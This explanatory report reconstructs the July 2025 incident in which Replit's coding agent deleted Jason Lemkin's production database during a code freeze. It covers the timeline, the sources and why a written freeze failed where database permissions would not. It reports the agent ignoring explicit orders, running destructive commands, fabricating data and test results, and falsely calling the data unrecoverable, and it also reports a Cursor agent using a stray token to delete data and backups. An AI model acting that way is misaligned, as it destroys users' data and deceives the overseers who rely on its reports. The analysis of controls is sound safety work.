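# The Replit coding agent's deletion of a production database during a code freeze, July 2025

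## Replit's agent and the app Jason Lemkin was building

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the American company Replit deleted the live database of a web app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands on a project by itself. Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had told the agent not to change anything. By SaaStr's count, it deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway and got the data back.

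### Replit in mid-2025

Replit started in 2016 as a website where people could write and run programs in a browser. It added Replit Agent in September 2024. In *Inside Replit's path to $100M ARR* (Poyar, 2025), Amjad Masad, the company's co-founder and chief executive, said that the agent had made more than two million apps in six months, and that about 100,000 of them were in production, meaning online and in use. According to SaaStr's *The $10M-$100M ARR Sprint*, Masad announced in June 2025 that annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of the company's current subscriptions) had passed $100 million, up from $10 million at the end of 2024.

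A user of the agent types a request in ordinary English. Neon, the company that supplies the databases behind Replit's apps, published a walkthrough in which a user asks for a leaderboard for a Snake game, where players can enter names of up to three characters. The agent proposes a plan to add a database table, connect the game to it, and change what the player sees. After the user approves the plan, the agent writes a file that defines the table, edits a second file to connect the game to the database, and edits a third to display the scores. The walkthrough shows no separate approvals for these steps. Often the agent adds a database without being asked, when it detects that an app must store data.

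The Stack reported that Lemkin's sessions ran on a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from Anthropic. Replit supplied the online workspace, the tools that let the models act on the project, and the servers that ran the finished app. On its home page in June 2025, *Turn your ideas into apps*, Replit promised a "pre-configured, production-grade database" in every project, with no separate setup. This spares people who have never programmed a good deal of tedious work, but it also means that the agent builds the app on the same platform that stores the app's data.

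Replit marketed its service for vibe coding, which means building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the code a model writes, often without reading it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase in February 2025 and thought the method good enough for throwaway weekend projects. Lemkin was far more ambitious and wanted an app he could sell. Replit's website encouraged such ambitions, billing the service as "the safest place for vibe coding", a slogan that both TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quoted after the deletion. The Register also found that Replit had promoted on social media the case of an operations manager "with 0 coding skills" who built software that saved his employer $145,000.

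The features listed around the "safest" slogan on Replit's home page were secure logins, protected storage for the keys to outside services, control over which colleagues may view or edit a project, and compliance with SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies handle data. These features govern who gets into a project, but the agent already has access and the right to change things, and none of them limits what it does there. Replit's safeguard against the agent's own mistakes was that the user could return the project to an earlier state afterward.

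### Databases, freezes and checkpoints

Professional developers normally keep at least two databases for an app. The production database holds the running app's real data, which in Lemkin's case was the records of executives and companies. The development database is a separate copy for building and testing. If the agent had emptied a development database, Lemkin would have lost only test records, and no user would have been harmed. But Replit used a single database for both purposes, and SaaStr acknowledges in its account that nobody there had thought of this.

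A database also has a schema, which defines its tables and columns but not the rows stored in them. The schema of the Snake leaderboard has columns for a short name, a whole-number score and a time. In an app like Lemkin's, the schema might have columns for each executive's name and employer, while the 1,206 executives are rows. A command that deletes every row leaves the schema unchanged, so the app still starts but has no data to show. Changing the schema of an existing database, for example by adding a column for job titles, is called a migration.

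A code freeze is a period when nobody may change the software, for example before a release. Lemkin's freeze consisted of written instructions to the agent, and SaaStr later said a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit at the time.

In Replit, a checkpoint is a saved state of a project, and a rollback returns the project to a checkpoint. The agent creates checkpoints automatically at suitable moments, such as when it completes a feature. For Lemkin, a rollback meant returning to a checkpoint from before the deletion, when the database still contained the executives' records.

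Replit had long let users return their code to earlier versions. In May 2025, two months before the incident, it launched App History, which tied each checkpoint to the state of the database too, so that users could restore their data as well. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes the mechanism from Neon's side. Neon records every change to a database and typically keeps the record for up to seven days. When a user wants to look at a checkpoint from three days ago, Replit asks Neon for a branch at that exact moment. A branch is a second version of the database that shares the original's stored data and saves only later changes separately, so Neon can create it at once without a full copy. Replit then loads the code and the agent's memory from the same moment and runs the old app on the branch, where the user can try it without touching the real database. If the user decides to go back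 for good, Replit replaces the current database with the branch.

At the time, a Replit rollback discarded everything that had happened after the checkpoint. Replit's quick-start guide listed the user's own edits, the agent's edits, the database changes and the conversation with the agent among the things that would be lost. The Stack quoted this public guide in its criticism of Lemkin and thought that he should have read it before he believed the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback now leaves the database alone unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring a production database is a separate procedure. Neither restriction applied to Lemkin's project in July 2025.

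### Lemkin and his project

Lemkin is an entrepreneur and investor. Fortune (2025) opened its story with "a software engineer's experiment" but called him a tech entrepreneur in the next paragraph, and TechTarget described him as the lead seed investor of SaaStr Fund, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, California. His own writing contradicts "software engineer", since he said he wanted to get from an idea to a finished commercial product with "No hiring developers. No coding it myself." A customer story that Replit later published describes him as a two-time founder who sold his last company to Adobe and lacked the technical capability to build what he had in mind. He was close to the kind of customer Replit's advertising addressed, although he had a large audience and far more money. He has said on his own site, SaaStr, that he has more than $100 million to invest.

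SaaStr runs an online community and events for founders of software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, which sell subscriptions to programs that customers use over the internet. Lemkin writes regularly on its site, and during the project he also posted almost daily on X. Those posts and articles are the main source for nearly everything known about the episode. He was a customer reporting in public as things happened, at first delighted and then furious. His later articles need a little more caution because he kept building apps on Replit, and SaaStr (2026) reports that Replit's leaders attended the SaaStr conference the next year.

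Lemkin first built a rough imitation of an existing product, Cluely, within hours and just for fun. In his first SaaStr article about Replit, he wrote that clicking "Deploy" and seeing it go live had thrilled him. For his second, more serious project, he wanted to build something that people would pay for and could not get elsewhere. That ruled out rebuilding Slack or Notion, which anyone can subscribe to for about $20 a month and which he thought no amateur could match. After two and a half days and $200, he judged himself 5 to 10 per cent of the way there.

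The product was a matchmaking service for company founders and the senior managers, or VPs, they try to hire. According to SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, written afterward, it was meant to use SaaStr's large database and relationships to make introductions that no other service offered. Landymore, in *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*, likewise describes the deleted entries as executives and companies from SaaStr's professional network. In the guide, Lemkin admits that the plan was too ambitious. The matching algorithm was so complicated that when it failed he could not find out why, and when it seemed to work he could not be sure. He had also put nearly everything on one or two pages of the app, which made faults hard to isolate. Unlike a programmer, who might have read the code, he could only ask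 the agent that had written it.

SaaStr reports that Lemkin put in more than 100 hours over nine days before the deletion, or more than eleven hours a day. The guide describes a month of nights and weekends, but Lemkin first used Replit only around 10 July, so most of that month must have come after the deletion.

The costs are better documented, though again only by Lemkin. He paid $25 a month for Replit's Core plan, and heavy use cost extra. On what he called day 7, he told SaaStr readers that he had checked his account three and a half days into the project and found $607.70 in additional charges. He had spent more than $200 the previous day, and he had set no budget or alert. He estimated that the most powerful settings, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking (the model works through a problem at length before it answers), cost a dollar a minute or slightly more. One two-minute session,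 in which the agent produced 192 lines of code in eight files, cost $2.45.

From this he predicted a bill of $8,000 for the month. At his average of about $173 a day, the total would be only about $5,200, and his phase-by-phase estimate came to $5,415, but he raised it because he expected to keep pushing the tool to its limits. He still considered $8,000 cheap compared with the $50,000 to $150,000 he thought a hired team would charge. He put his chances of finishing without a developer at 50 per cent and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, "At least since being a kid."

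The Stack called the app a "swiftly created pet project" and found the word "production" rather grand for it. Lemkin's guide gives that view some support, since he wrote there that the app was impossible to secure or maintain properly and would have been unsuitable for production even if it had worked. SaaStr's account of the deletion, however, describes live business data. Both descriptions can be true if the records were real and the app was unfinished. The loss would then have fallen mainly on SaaStr, which had put its contacts into the app, and much less on any paying customers.

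## The order of events, 10 to 23 July 2025

Lemkin numbered the days in his posts on X, and the numbers are a more reliable guide to the dates than the press reports. TechTarget matches Day 4 with 13 July and Day 8 with 17 July, so Day 1 was Thursday 10 July. Rebholz (2025) goes through the posts by date in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, on the blog of the security company Evoke, and also says Lemkin started building that day.

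The Register dates several of the posts one day later. It puts the Day 7 post on 17 July and Lemkin's news that the rollback had worked on 19 July, although the copy of that news post in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) is dated 18 July. X shows dates in the reader's own time zone, so a reporter far east of California would see this shift. That probably explains the whole difference, and the American dates are safer.

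### 10 to 16 July

Lemkin started posting about the project on 11 July. His rough goal was a working app within 30 days, according to Gil in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*.

The Register dates Lemkin's first SaaStr article about Replit to 12 July. The article describes the thrill of clicking "Deploy", but much of it is cautious. Lemkin thought vibe coding suited prototypes, small internal tools and niche products that nobody sold yet. He would still buy an established product for software that had "to work flawlessly at 3 AM" when the biggest customer called. He also praised Replit for doing part of its own testing. According to Rebholz, Lemkin was spending about 80 per cent of his time that day testing the app himself, clicking through it and looking for bugs.

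The trouble began on 13 July, Day 4, when the app stopped working and faults that Lemkin thought he had fixed kept coming back. The agent also added invented people to the database and overwrote it "without asking", in words that Rebholz quotes. Gil also dates the first overwriting to Day 4. So Lemkin had a warning, four days before the deletion, that the agent could alter his data without his consent.

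Rebholz's humorous retelling on a vendor's blog is the only source for the next two days, and it is useful mainly for the sequence of events. On 14 July the work went better for a while, until Lemkin caught the agent making up data again. He worried that it would keep overwriting his code. On 15 July he began to separate each day's changes from the rest so that he could keep what already worked.

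On 16 July, Day 7, Lemkin published a post calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. In it he also added up his bill and wrote that he was "not even mad about it". By then he had been both enthusiastic and annoyed for days, although The Register dates the change in his mood to 17 July. Gil and Rebholz both report that on Day 7 the agent described its own behaviour as "lazy and deceptive" after it had filled in test results with fixed values.

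### 17 July and the night that followed

On Thursday 17 July, Day 8, Lemkin wrote that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day", and complained of fake data, fake reports and a false account of a unit test (an automatic check of one small part of a program). He had the agent write a letter of apology. The letter went to Replit's team, according to Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, and Lemkin then objected that it was full of half-truths. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he ended Day 8 in fairly good spirits, because he liked discussing ideas with the agent and liked how it wrote.

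His own summary of the day is consistent with that. He got up early, keen to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes", and by the end of the day he and the agent had rewritten and much improved the app's core pages. He wrote that the agent then "deleted our production database".

That summary is the best evidence for the date. Lemkin headed it Day 9, LatestLY's copy is dated 18 July, and it places the events "Yesterday". Read literally, this means the agent deleted the data on 17 July, Day 8, after a full day's work. Gil also gives Day 8. But Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the loss on Day 9, and Athrappully calls 17 July the day before the deletion. Rebholz's account could reconcile these dates. In it, Lemkin worked past midnight and found the database empty in the early hours of 18 July, so he may well have called the whole session "yesterday".

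Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom*, a newsletter from the following week, suggests an earlier time. It says that Lemkin laid out the details on Thursday evening. If so, the deletion happened before midnight. The Day 9 summary links to an existing thread of his conversations with the agent, so he had evidently begun to publish before he wrote it. Posts made late on Thursday in California could also be dated Friday in time zones further east. The public evidence does not date the deletion more precisely than the night of 17 to 18 July.

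Lemkin may have discovered the deletion some time after it happened. In one of his first posts about the loss, he wrote that if Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now" there would be "hell to pay". According to the opening paragraphs of Fast Company's report on Replit's side of the story, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and later returned to the project to find the records gone. The Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces those paragraphs. Neither Lemkin's post nor the Fast Company account says how long he was away.

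The agent's explanation does not clarify the timing either, because it wrote that the database already "appeared empty" when it ran the command it then blamed for the deletion. *Artificial intelligence*, a report by the German technology publisher heise, adds that by this point Lemkin was apparently running the agent on Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4 because of cost and performance.

### 18 July: disclosure and restoration

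The post that made the episode famous is dated 18 July and reads, "@Replit goes rogue during a code freeze and shutdown and deletes our entire database." By 23 July it had almost 2.5 million views, according to Athrappully. Lemkin attached screenshots of his conversation with the agent. He had asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze. The agent said yes and listed what it had destroyed and which of his instructions it had broken. When he asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it gave 95.

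Lemkin also posted on 18 July that the agent had said the data could not be restored. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", he wrote. If the agent deleted the records the night before, they were missing for about a day at most.

Reports differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it "manually", and Gil writes that he retrieved it himself. heise reports that a backup existed and could be imported, while Fast Company credits Replit. These accounts differ mostly in wording, since Lemkin used Replit's own rollback function. His post, the only first-hand account, doesn't identify the checkpoint he chose. The rollback may have erased some of the pages he had rewritten on Thursday.

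Masad, Replit's chief executive, later wrote that he saw the posts on the morning of Friday 18 July and immediately contacted Lemkin to offer help.

### The weekend, Masad's reply and the end of the experiment

Lemkin went on using Replit. In a post that The Register dates to 19 July (perhaps 18 July in California), he accepted that the rollback had worked but complained that Replit did not cleanly separate the development version of an app from the live one. The next day he tried another freeze. He wrote that no one could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and that the agent had broken his new one seconds after he posted this. He then found that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test would not delete a database, and concluded that the service was not ready for the non-programmers it was meant to attract.

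Masad replied publicly on Sunday 20 July. He confirmed that Replit's agent had deleted data from the production database, called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised technical changes, a refund and a postmortem (an investigation into what had gone wrong). LatestLY's copy of the post carries Sunday's date, and TechTarget and Athrappully agree with it, but Runtime says Saturday morning and Gil says Monday. The post's wording is fairly strong evidence for Sunday, since Masad wrote that his team had been working "around the weekend", and Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes him promising "More tomorrow". Runtime reports that Replit released a beta version of separate development and production databases on Monday 21 July. Lemkin replied to Masad, "Mega improvements - love it!"

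Cybernews published its first report on Monday at 13:20 GMT and added Masad's reply only on Tuesday afternoon. Masad had replied from his personal account, and The Register, which had asked Replit for comment, wrote that none of the company's social media accounts had addressed Lemkin's posts.

On 18 July Lemkin wrote that he would "never trust" Replit again. On 22 July he posted that he had started using it again, because he doubted that other platforms would be much better and he now knew this one. He still distrusted the agents, writing the same day that they were extremely powerful but that no one could trust them. He thought the damage could have been far worse at a bigger company.

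In comments Fortune published on 23 July, he called the experience "good, important steps on a journey" and said that vibe-coded apps were not yet ready for many commercial uses. The 30-day experiment had no formal end. More than 100 days after he started vibe coding, he wrote in a SaaStr article that he had been unable to finish this first project.

### What the agent deleted

The figures for the loss, "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies", come from the agent, which gave them in a screenshotted message confirming the deletion. SaaStr later repeated them in its own account, so they look like the customer's count, but neither Lemkin nor Replit has published an independent count, such as a query run on the restored database. The agent had spent the week inventing records and test results, and the plus sign is odd because a database returns an exact number. Still, Lemkin knew his own data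 and adopted the figures without correction, which is some reason to think they are roughly right.

Together they come to at least 2,402 records, so Tom's Hardware's phrase "thousands of entries" is fair. The figure of 4,000 in several headlines is the number of fictional people the agent had created, not the number of records lost.

The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". That cannot be true of the app, which was about eight days old, but it might be true of the contacts, which SaaStr had collected over a longer period. The agent had no obvious way of knowing how long that had taken. heise reports that Lemkin estimated he lost about 100 hours of work. That is close to the 100-plus hours he had spent on the whole project before the deletion, and the rollback restored at least the database, so it seems more likely that he meant the time he had invested than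 the time he could not get back.

Lemkin said publicly that the records were real and that the app was a demo. Runtime concluded that no actual user data had been harmed.

### Errors that spread in the coverage

Few of the reporters had sources beyond Lemkin's posts, and some errors spread widely. Gil's headline and one from The Cyber Express use the word "codebase", although Gil's article describes a deleted database. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, treats the loss as permanent. Its text is labelled "AI generated". Five days after Lemkin announced the recovery, Athrappully still wrote that he had "no ability to roll back the changes", in an article that also quotes Masad on backups and a one-click restore. CPO Magazine mentions over 1,200 executive contacts but omits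 the companies.

| Claim in the coverage | Where it appears | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the "codebase" | Gil (headline); The Cyber Express (headline) | It deleted the contents of the database |
| The loss was permanent | OECD; Athrappully | A rollback restored the data, as Lemkin posted on 18 July |
| The agent destroyed months of work | LatestLY, following the agent | The app was about eight days old |
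| "Over 1,190" or "nearly 1,200" companies | Fortune; Gil | The agent's count was "1,196+" |
| The deletion fell on Day 9 | Athrappully | Night of 17 to 18 July, between Day 8 and Day 9 |
| Masad replied on Saturday, or on Monday | Runtime; Gil | Sunday 20 July |

The company counts differ only through harmless rounding. The claim that the data was permanently lost is a more serious error, because it repeats as fact the agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered.

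### The public evidence

Most of the evidence available outside Replit comes from Lemkin's posts on X and their screenshots. He chose which parts of the conversation to show, and The Stack pointed out that he published neither his exact prompts nor the entire sequence of events. The Register and TechTarget wrote only that the messages "appear" or "appeared" to be the agent's. Lemkin also wrote articles for SaaStr and made a LinkedIn video that neither The Register nor Cybernews dates. In the video he says that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours "last week" and that the agent had lied to him "all weekend". "All weekend" could mean 12 and 13 July, when the invented people first appeared, or the weekend after the deletion.

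Masad's post of 20 July, which confirms that the agent deleted production data, is the strongest single piece of evidence. It comes from the company that ran the servers, does not depend on anything the agent wrote, and contains an embarrassing admission. It does not give the time of the deletion, the command used or the number of records deleted. The press interviews, chiefly Lemkin's statement to Fortune and Fast Company's exclusive, add Lemkin's and Masad's recollections.

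Two public registers of AI failures also list the episode, but neither adds first-hand evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* gives the date as 18 July and is based on five press reports. Its summary uses "reportedly" throughout and correctly notes that the agent was wrong about the rollback. The entry also lists the "end users of the SaaStr database" among those allegedly harmed, though none of the press accounts identifies such a person. The OECD's monitor gathers news reports automatically, and its summary wrongly describes the data loss as permanent, so it is weak evidence.

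No execution log has turned up in public that shows the platform's own list of the commands that ran, with their times and results. The reported hour of the deletion, number of rows deleted and command responsible therefore all come from text the agent produced afterwards, when Lemkin was demanding an explanation.

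## The code freeze and why it did not bind the agent

Lemkin never published the messages in which he ordered the freeze. Its wording is known only from what he and the agent wrote after the deletion, so the evidence that he gave such an order is stronger than the evidence for its exact terms.

### The orders and their wording

Press reports attribute three instructions to Lemkin. The name of the first comes from his question to the agent, which asked whether it had deleted the database during a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware takes the second from the agent's reply, in which the agent listed the directives it had broken. The third comes from SFist, a San Francisco news site, which credits PCMag and describes screenshots of the agent's admissions.

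| Instruction | Wording | Who wrote these words | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | "code and action freeze" | Lemkin, after the deletion | Tom's Hardware |
| Ask before changing anything | "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" | The agent, after the deletion | Tom's Hardware |
| Show changes first | "always show all proposed changes before implementing" | The agent, after the deletion | SFist, from PCMag |

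The word "action" in the first row matters because a code freeze usually covers only the program, and a command that deletes database records changes no code. In his post of 18 July, Lemkin wrote of a "code freeze and shutdown", while the Fast Company opening reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* mentions only an order to "freeze" the code. That narrower wording arguably does not cover the deletion, but the second instruction does, because deleting records is a change and Lemkin had not permitted one.

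Two of the three wordings of the freeze instruction come from the agent, which had been inventing records all week. They are probably still close to what Lemkin wrote, since he published the screenshots himself as proof of what the agent had ignored.

Lemkin's freeze had no tools to enforce it. Fortune described it as "a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems", which is a fair description of a freeze in a professional team, where the release tools reject changes until someone lifts it.

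Many retellings add that Lemkin repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. In a LinkedIn video quoted by The Register, he said, "I explicitly told it eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this." But The Register places the remark directly after the 4,000 invented people, so "this" may mean making up data. SaaStr's own account connects the number to the freeze and refers to "eleven separate warnings in ALL CAPS". Lemkin plausibly did repeat himself in capitals, since the second instruction in the table is partly in capitals. But both versions come from his side and neither includes the eleven messages, so the exact count and what the warnings forbade remain unconfirmed.

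### From a sentence to a command

A coding agent works in a loop, and the user's order enters it as text.

1. The platform assembles one long text for the model. It contains the platform's standing instructions, a description of the tools, any file of rules kept with the project, the conversation so far and the output of earlier commands. The freeze is a line or two of this.
2. The model processes the whole text and generates a continuation, which is either a reply to the user or a request to run a command.
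3. If it is a command, the platform runs it with whatever access rights the agent has.
4. The platform adds the result to the text, and the loop starts again.

The freeze can only have an effect in step 2. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a line that forbids changes makes a forbidden command less likely. But the same text also contains reasons to act, such as the user's wish for a working app, a failed test or a query that returned nothing. The model has no separate list of prohibitions that overrides these reasons. Its output depends on all of the text and is sometimes the forbidden command. In step 3, no program checks the command against the freeze.

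Repeating the order changes the balance in step 2, perhaps usefully. The Stack mocked Lemkin for scolding a model like a wayward employee, but its editor conceded that this sometimes works. Repeating the order does not change step 3, however, even after eleven warnings.

Lemkin also wanted to keep talking to the agent during the freeze. SaaStr writes that a discussion-only mode would have let its team keep asking questions. Without one, each question restarted the agent's loop with every tool available. If a user asks during a freeze why a page of the app is blank, for example, the model may request a look at the database, find what looks like a fault, and then request a repair. A human colleague would probably ask first whether the freeze still applied. The agent might ask too, but nothing required it to.

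### Whether the order got lost in a long conversation

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software built around it often shortens or summarises the older parts of a long conversation. An order given early can be lost this way. Fortune lists "context retention" among the general weaknesses of AI coding tools, and Lemkin wrote in an early article for SaaStr that agents become more unpredictable the deeper you get into a project. That article does not mention the freeze, and no published account traces what happened to his order as the conversation grew.

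Two details are weak evidence that the agent had not simply lost the freeze instruction from its context. After the deletion, the agent reproduced the instruction about "NO MORE CHANGES", apparently word for word. This suggests that the text was still available to the model, unless the agent made up the wording or found it again when Lemkin demanded an explanation. Lemkin also said that the agent broke a second freeze, on 20 July, in "our >very< first talk of the day", when the order was still fresh. But the new talk may have carried over older material, and Lemkin did not publish what he had ordered or what the agent changed. The second violation still fits the simpler explanation that the order was in the model's context and the model produced a forbidden command anyway.

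### A written rule and a read-only login

A permission works at a different point in the process. Suppose that the contacts are in a table called `executives` with 1,206 rows, and that the agent issues the command `DELETE FROM executives;`, which removes every row. (This is an illustration. The command that the agent really ran is uncertain.)

When a code freeze is a written rule, the instruction to make no more changes is part of the text given to the model. The model still produces the delete command, and the platform passes it to the database. The database checks whether the login used has permission to delete from the table, which it does because the agent needs that permission to build the app. The database then deletes 1,206 rows and returns that number. It never receives Lemkin's order, so the order plays no part in the check.

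An administrator could have given the agent a login that could read the table but not alter it. This is set once, and the database stores the setting. If the same model had then received the same freeze order and issued the same command, the database would have returned an error such as "permission denied for table executives", and all 1,206 rows would have remained. This would have happened whether the model misread the order, lost it or never had it.

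With a read-only login, the agent could not add or correct contacts, so nobody could build an app like Lemkin's that way for long. During a freeze, though, the user wants exactly that restriction. The login would protect only the data. To freeze the whole project, Replit would also have had to lock the program's files and block the publishing of new versions.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a scale for insurers, scoring from 0 to 3 how firmly an organisation has limited what its AI system can do. A prohibition that exists only in a prompt scores 0, the same as no prohibition, if the system can still carry out the forbidden action. Higher scores require controls outside the model, such as an access policy that denies deletion or an approval step that someone else controls. Leung and colleagues offer their cases as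 illustrations and have not validated the scale, but the reasoning behind it is ordinary security practice.

One of their cases also shows how a restricted login can fail. In April 2026 a coding agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the founder's account, which Leung and colleagues summarise, the agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment, searched the code and found an access token that someone had created for unrelated work on internet domains. The token also permitted deletion. Despite explicit instructions, the agent removed the live data and the backups stored with it in one call, which took nine seconds by the founder's count. A read-only login to the database would not have stopped this, because restricting permissions protects the data only if the restrictions cover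 every credential the agent can reach.

The platform could also have enforced Lemkin's third instruction, to show all changes first, by holding each command until the user approved it. Leung and colleagues count human review as only partial protection. They cite Anthropic's analysis of its own tool, Claude Code, in which users approved most requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. A user who cannot read code may also not understand what he is approving, though he could still answer a plain-English question about whether to delete the records of 1,206 executives.

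### What Replit offered in July 2025

Replit had no lock of this kind, which is why SaaStr concluded that no one could enforce a true freeze there. SaaStr's account adds that users could plan with the agent only where it could also make destructive changes. SaaStr was the injured party, but Masad's reply supports this. He wrote that Replit had heard the "code freeze" complaint and was working on a mode for planning and chat, which would have been an odd answer if customers could already enforce a freeze. According to The Stack, Lemkin was not the only user to complain that the agent ignored freezes.

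Tom's Hardware took Masad's reply to mean that the agent would obey the "code freeze command" in future. There was no such command, and Masad had promised only a planning mode. SaaStr noticed the difference and doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze, presumably because the user must remember to switch it on.

SaaStr calls this a problem of all vibe coding platforms. That may be true of products for people who do not program, but less true of coding tools in general. An anonymous commenter on the Tom's Hardware report, who had not used Replit, wrote that Cursor and Windsurf by default propose each code change and wait for approval. That is weak evidence, and the PocketOS incident shows that an agent in Cursor could still delete a database. Even so, an approval step for code was a familiar idea by July 2025.

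Lemkin could reliably freeze the project only if he stopped messaging the agent. That would have ended the conversations he was enjoying, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Replit told him he had to.

### The dispute over fault

The critics are right on the technical point. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone" and that organisations should use the controls professional developers already know. Better wording could not reliably prevent the written rule from failing in the worked example, so anyone who needs to keep a program away from data should remove its access to that data.

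The Stack's version of the criticism is harsher and less convincing. It complains that Lemkin had not read the manual, but it relies on the passage about rollback, which doesn't cover whether the agent would obey an order. His experience of the product gave him some reason to expect that it would. Replit's customers type instructions in English and watch the agent carry them out. A customer who has seen this work hundreds of times has no obvious reason to suspect that "change nothing" is a different kind of instruction from "build this page", or that it needs a technical lock to enforce it.

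Lemkin's defenders can add that Replit sought customers who would not know this. The headline of Albergotti's January 2025 Semafor interview, *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs*, quotes Masad as saying, "We don't care about professional coders anymore". Most of the customers Replit wanted instead had never set up a database login. A newcomer could easily have taken the "safest place" slogan to cover the agent as well.

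This defence is strong for Replit's customers in general but weaker for Lemkin, an experienced software founder who talked about these products in public. On the morning of 17 July, hours before the deletion, the podcast 20VC (2025) released an episode with him as a guest that compared Replit with Lovable and Cursor. The episode is weak evidence by itself, because he could know the market for coding tools without knowing how they handle permissions. His own posts are better evidence that, by the time of the deletion, he knew the agent did not reliably follow his orders. On Day 7, as Gil reports, the agent apologised for doing what he had "explicitly" told it not to do, and his summary of the deletion mentions that it had been ignoring freezes constantly.

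Lemkin seems to have underestimated how much was at stake. In its account, SaaStr wrote "Our fault?" about the shared database, which had surprised everyone there. If development and production had used separate databases, a broken freeze would have lost him some code and tried his patience. On 22 July, in a post that SFist reproduces, he wrote that users must fully understand what data agents can touch, "because they will touch it", and that this mattered more than he had understood a week earlier.

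Lemkin had no lock, but he could have kept the real contacts out of an unfinished app or kept a separate copy of them, so the claim that he had no other control is only partly true. He doesn't seem to have given these options much weight. He told Fortune that even if he had known then how unreliable AI was, "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the agent's statements about the loss. Over the following months he moved closer to his critics. According to SaaStr, he argued on the 20VC podcast after the incident that a clever colleague who can't be trusted must be fired or put on "the tightest leash possible". Later, after building more than ten apps with AI coding tools, he told SaaStr's readers that founders who don't code would still have to learn "some actual software development practices".

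Masad's statement that the deletion "should never be possible" places the responsibility on Replit rather than on its customer. A chief executive facing a public relations problem has reasons to be gracious, but he was right, because only Replit could have built a freeze that the agent could not break. Lemkin bears a smaller share of the fault for leaving real contacts accessible to an agent that he had watched disobey him for days.

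Lemkin's mistake was not limited to beginners. Nine months after his loss, PocketOS, an established software business using a tool made for programmers, also had instructions forbidding the agent to touch production but nothing in place to enforce them.

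## How the agent could delete live data

The agent did so much damage when it broke the code freeze because it worked on the same records as the finished app. On Replit in July 2025, any database command the agent ran while building the app immediately acted on Lemkin's real contacts.

### One database for building and for live use

Replit's blog post of 21 July, which announced separate databases, said that apps had until then used "a single database for both development and live customer data". PulseAugur's *Replit enhances AI coding with safer deployments and enterprise data integrations* reproduces that opening. heise adds that the preview, the trial run of the app that a user sees in the workspace, used the same database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* calls this the biggest of five problems and writes that the agent had "direct access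 to production databases during development sessions". Replit and its customer agree on this point, and Replit is unlikely to have described such a weakness if its product did not have it.

Changes to the app's code went live only when Lemkin clicked "Deploy", so someone could catch a bad edit before visitors saw it. But changes to data took effect immediately, so if the agent deleted a contact to try out a new button, the contact disappeared from the live app as well.

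According to a Plushcap summary of a Replit post, the company was sandboxing the agent at the operating-system level, limiting what it could touch on the machine, so that it could not accidentally erase key files. This does little to protect a database on another company's servers, which the agent reaches over the network with a valid login.

The same post announced that Replit was introducing separate development and production databases. The summary is undated, but it describes App History, which Replit launched in May 2025, as a new feature. In a post that The Register dates to 19 July, before Masad had replied in public, Lemkin wrote that Replit was saying improvements were "coming soon". Replit may therefore have recognised the weakness before the agent exposed it, although this evidence is thin.

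### From the workspace to the live tables

Replit's documentation advises users to let the agent set up the database and connect the app to it. The app connects through a connection string, which contains the server's address, the database's name, a user name and a password. Programmers normally keep this string out of the code and store it under a name that the code can look up. In a check that Replit recommends to users in advice from 2026, that name is `DATABASE_URL`. The name is an old convention, though, and in July 2025 a Replit project had only one database for it to point to.

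Suppose a founder opened Lemkin's live app to look for a sales chief. The app used its connection string to log in to the database and request rows from a table called `executives`. Meanwhile, the agent started a program in the workspace to test a new search page. That program's connection string led to the same database, and it reached the same table. Both connections had valid logins, and the database server had no way to identify one of them as a test.

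Because the agent was building the app, its login let it change and delete whole tables as well as rows. A connection string doesn't have to identify a database as live, and no published account shows whether Replit told the model in its standing instructions that it was working on real records.

### The command in the screenshots

Lemkin's screenshots show the command the agent said it ran. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* has the fullest transcription. The agent first wrote that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in, "but now the database appears empty", and that something must have cleared the data in between. In a later message, it admitted running `npm run db:push` without his permission. It wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database, and that it had thought the command safe because a tool called Drizzle had reported "No changes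 detected." It added that Lemkin had immediately answered "No" and "Stop", but "it was already too late".

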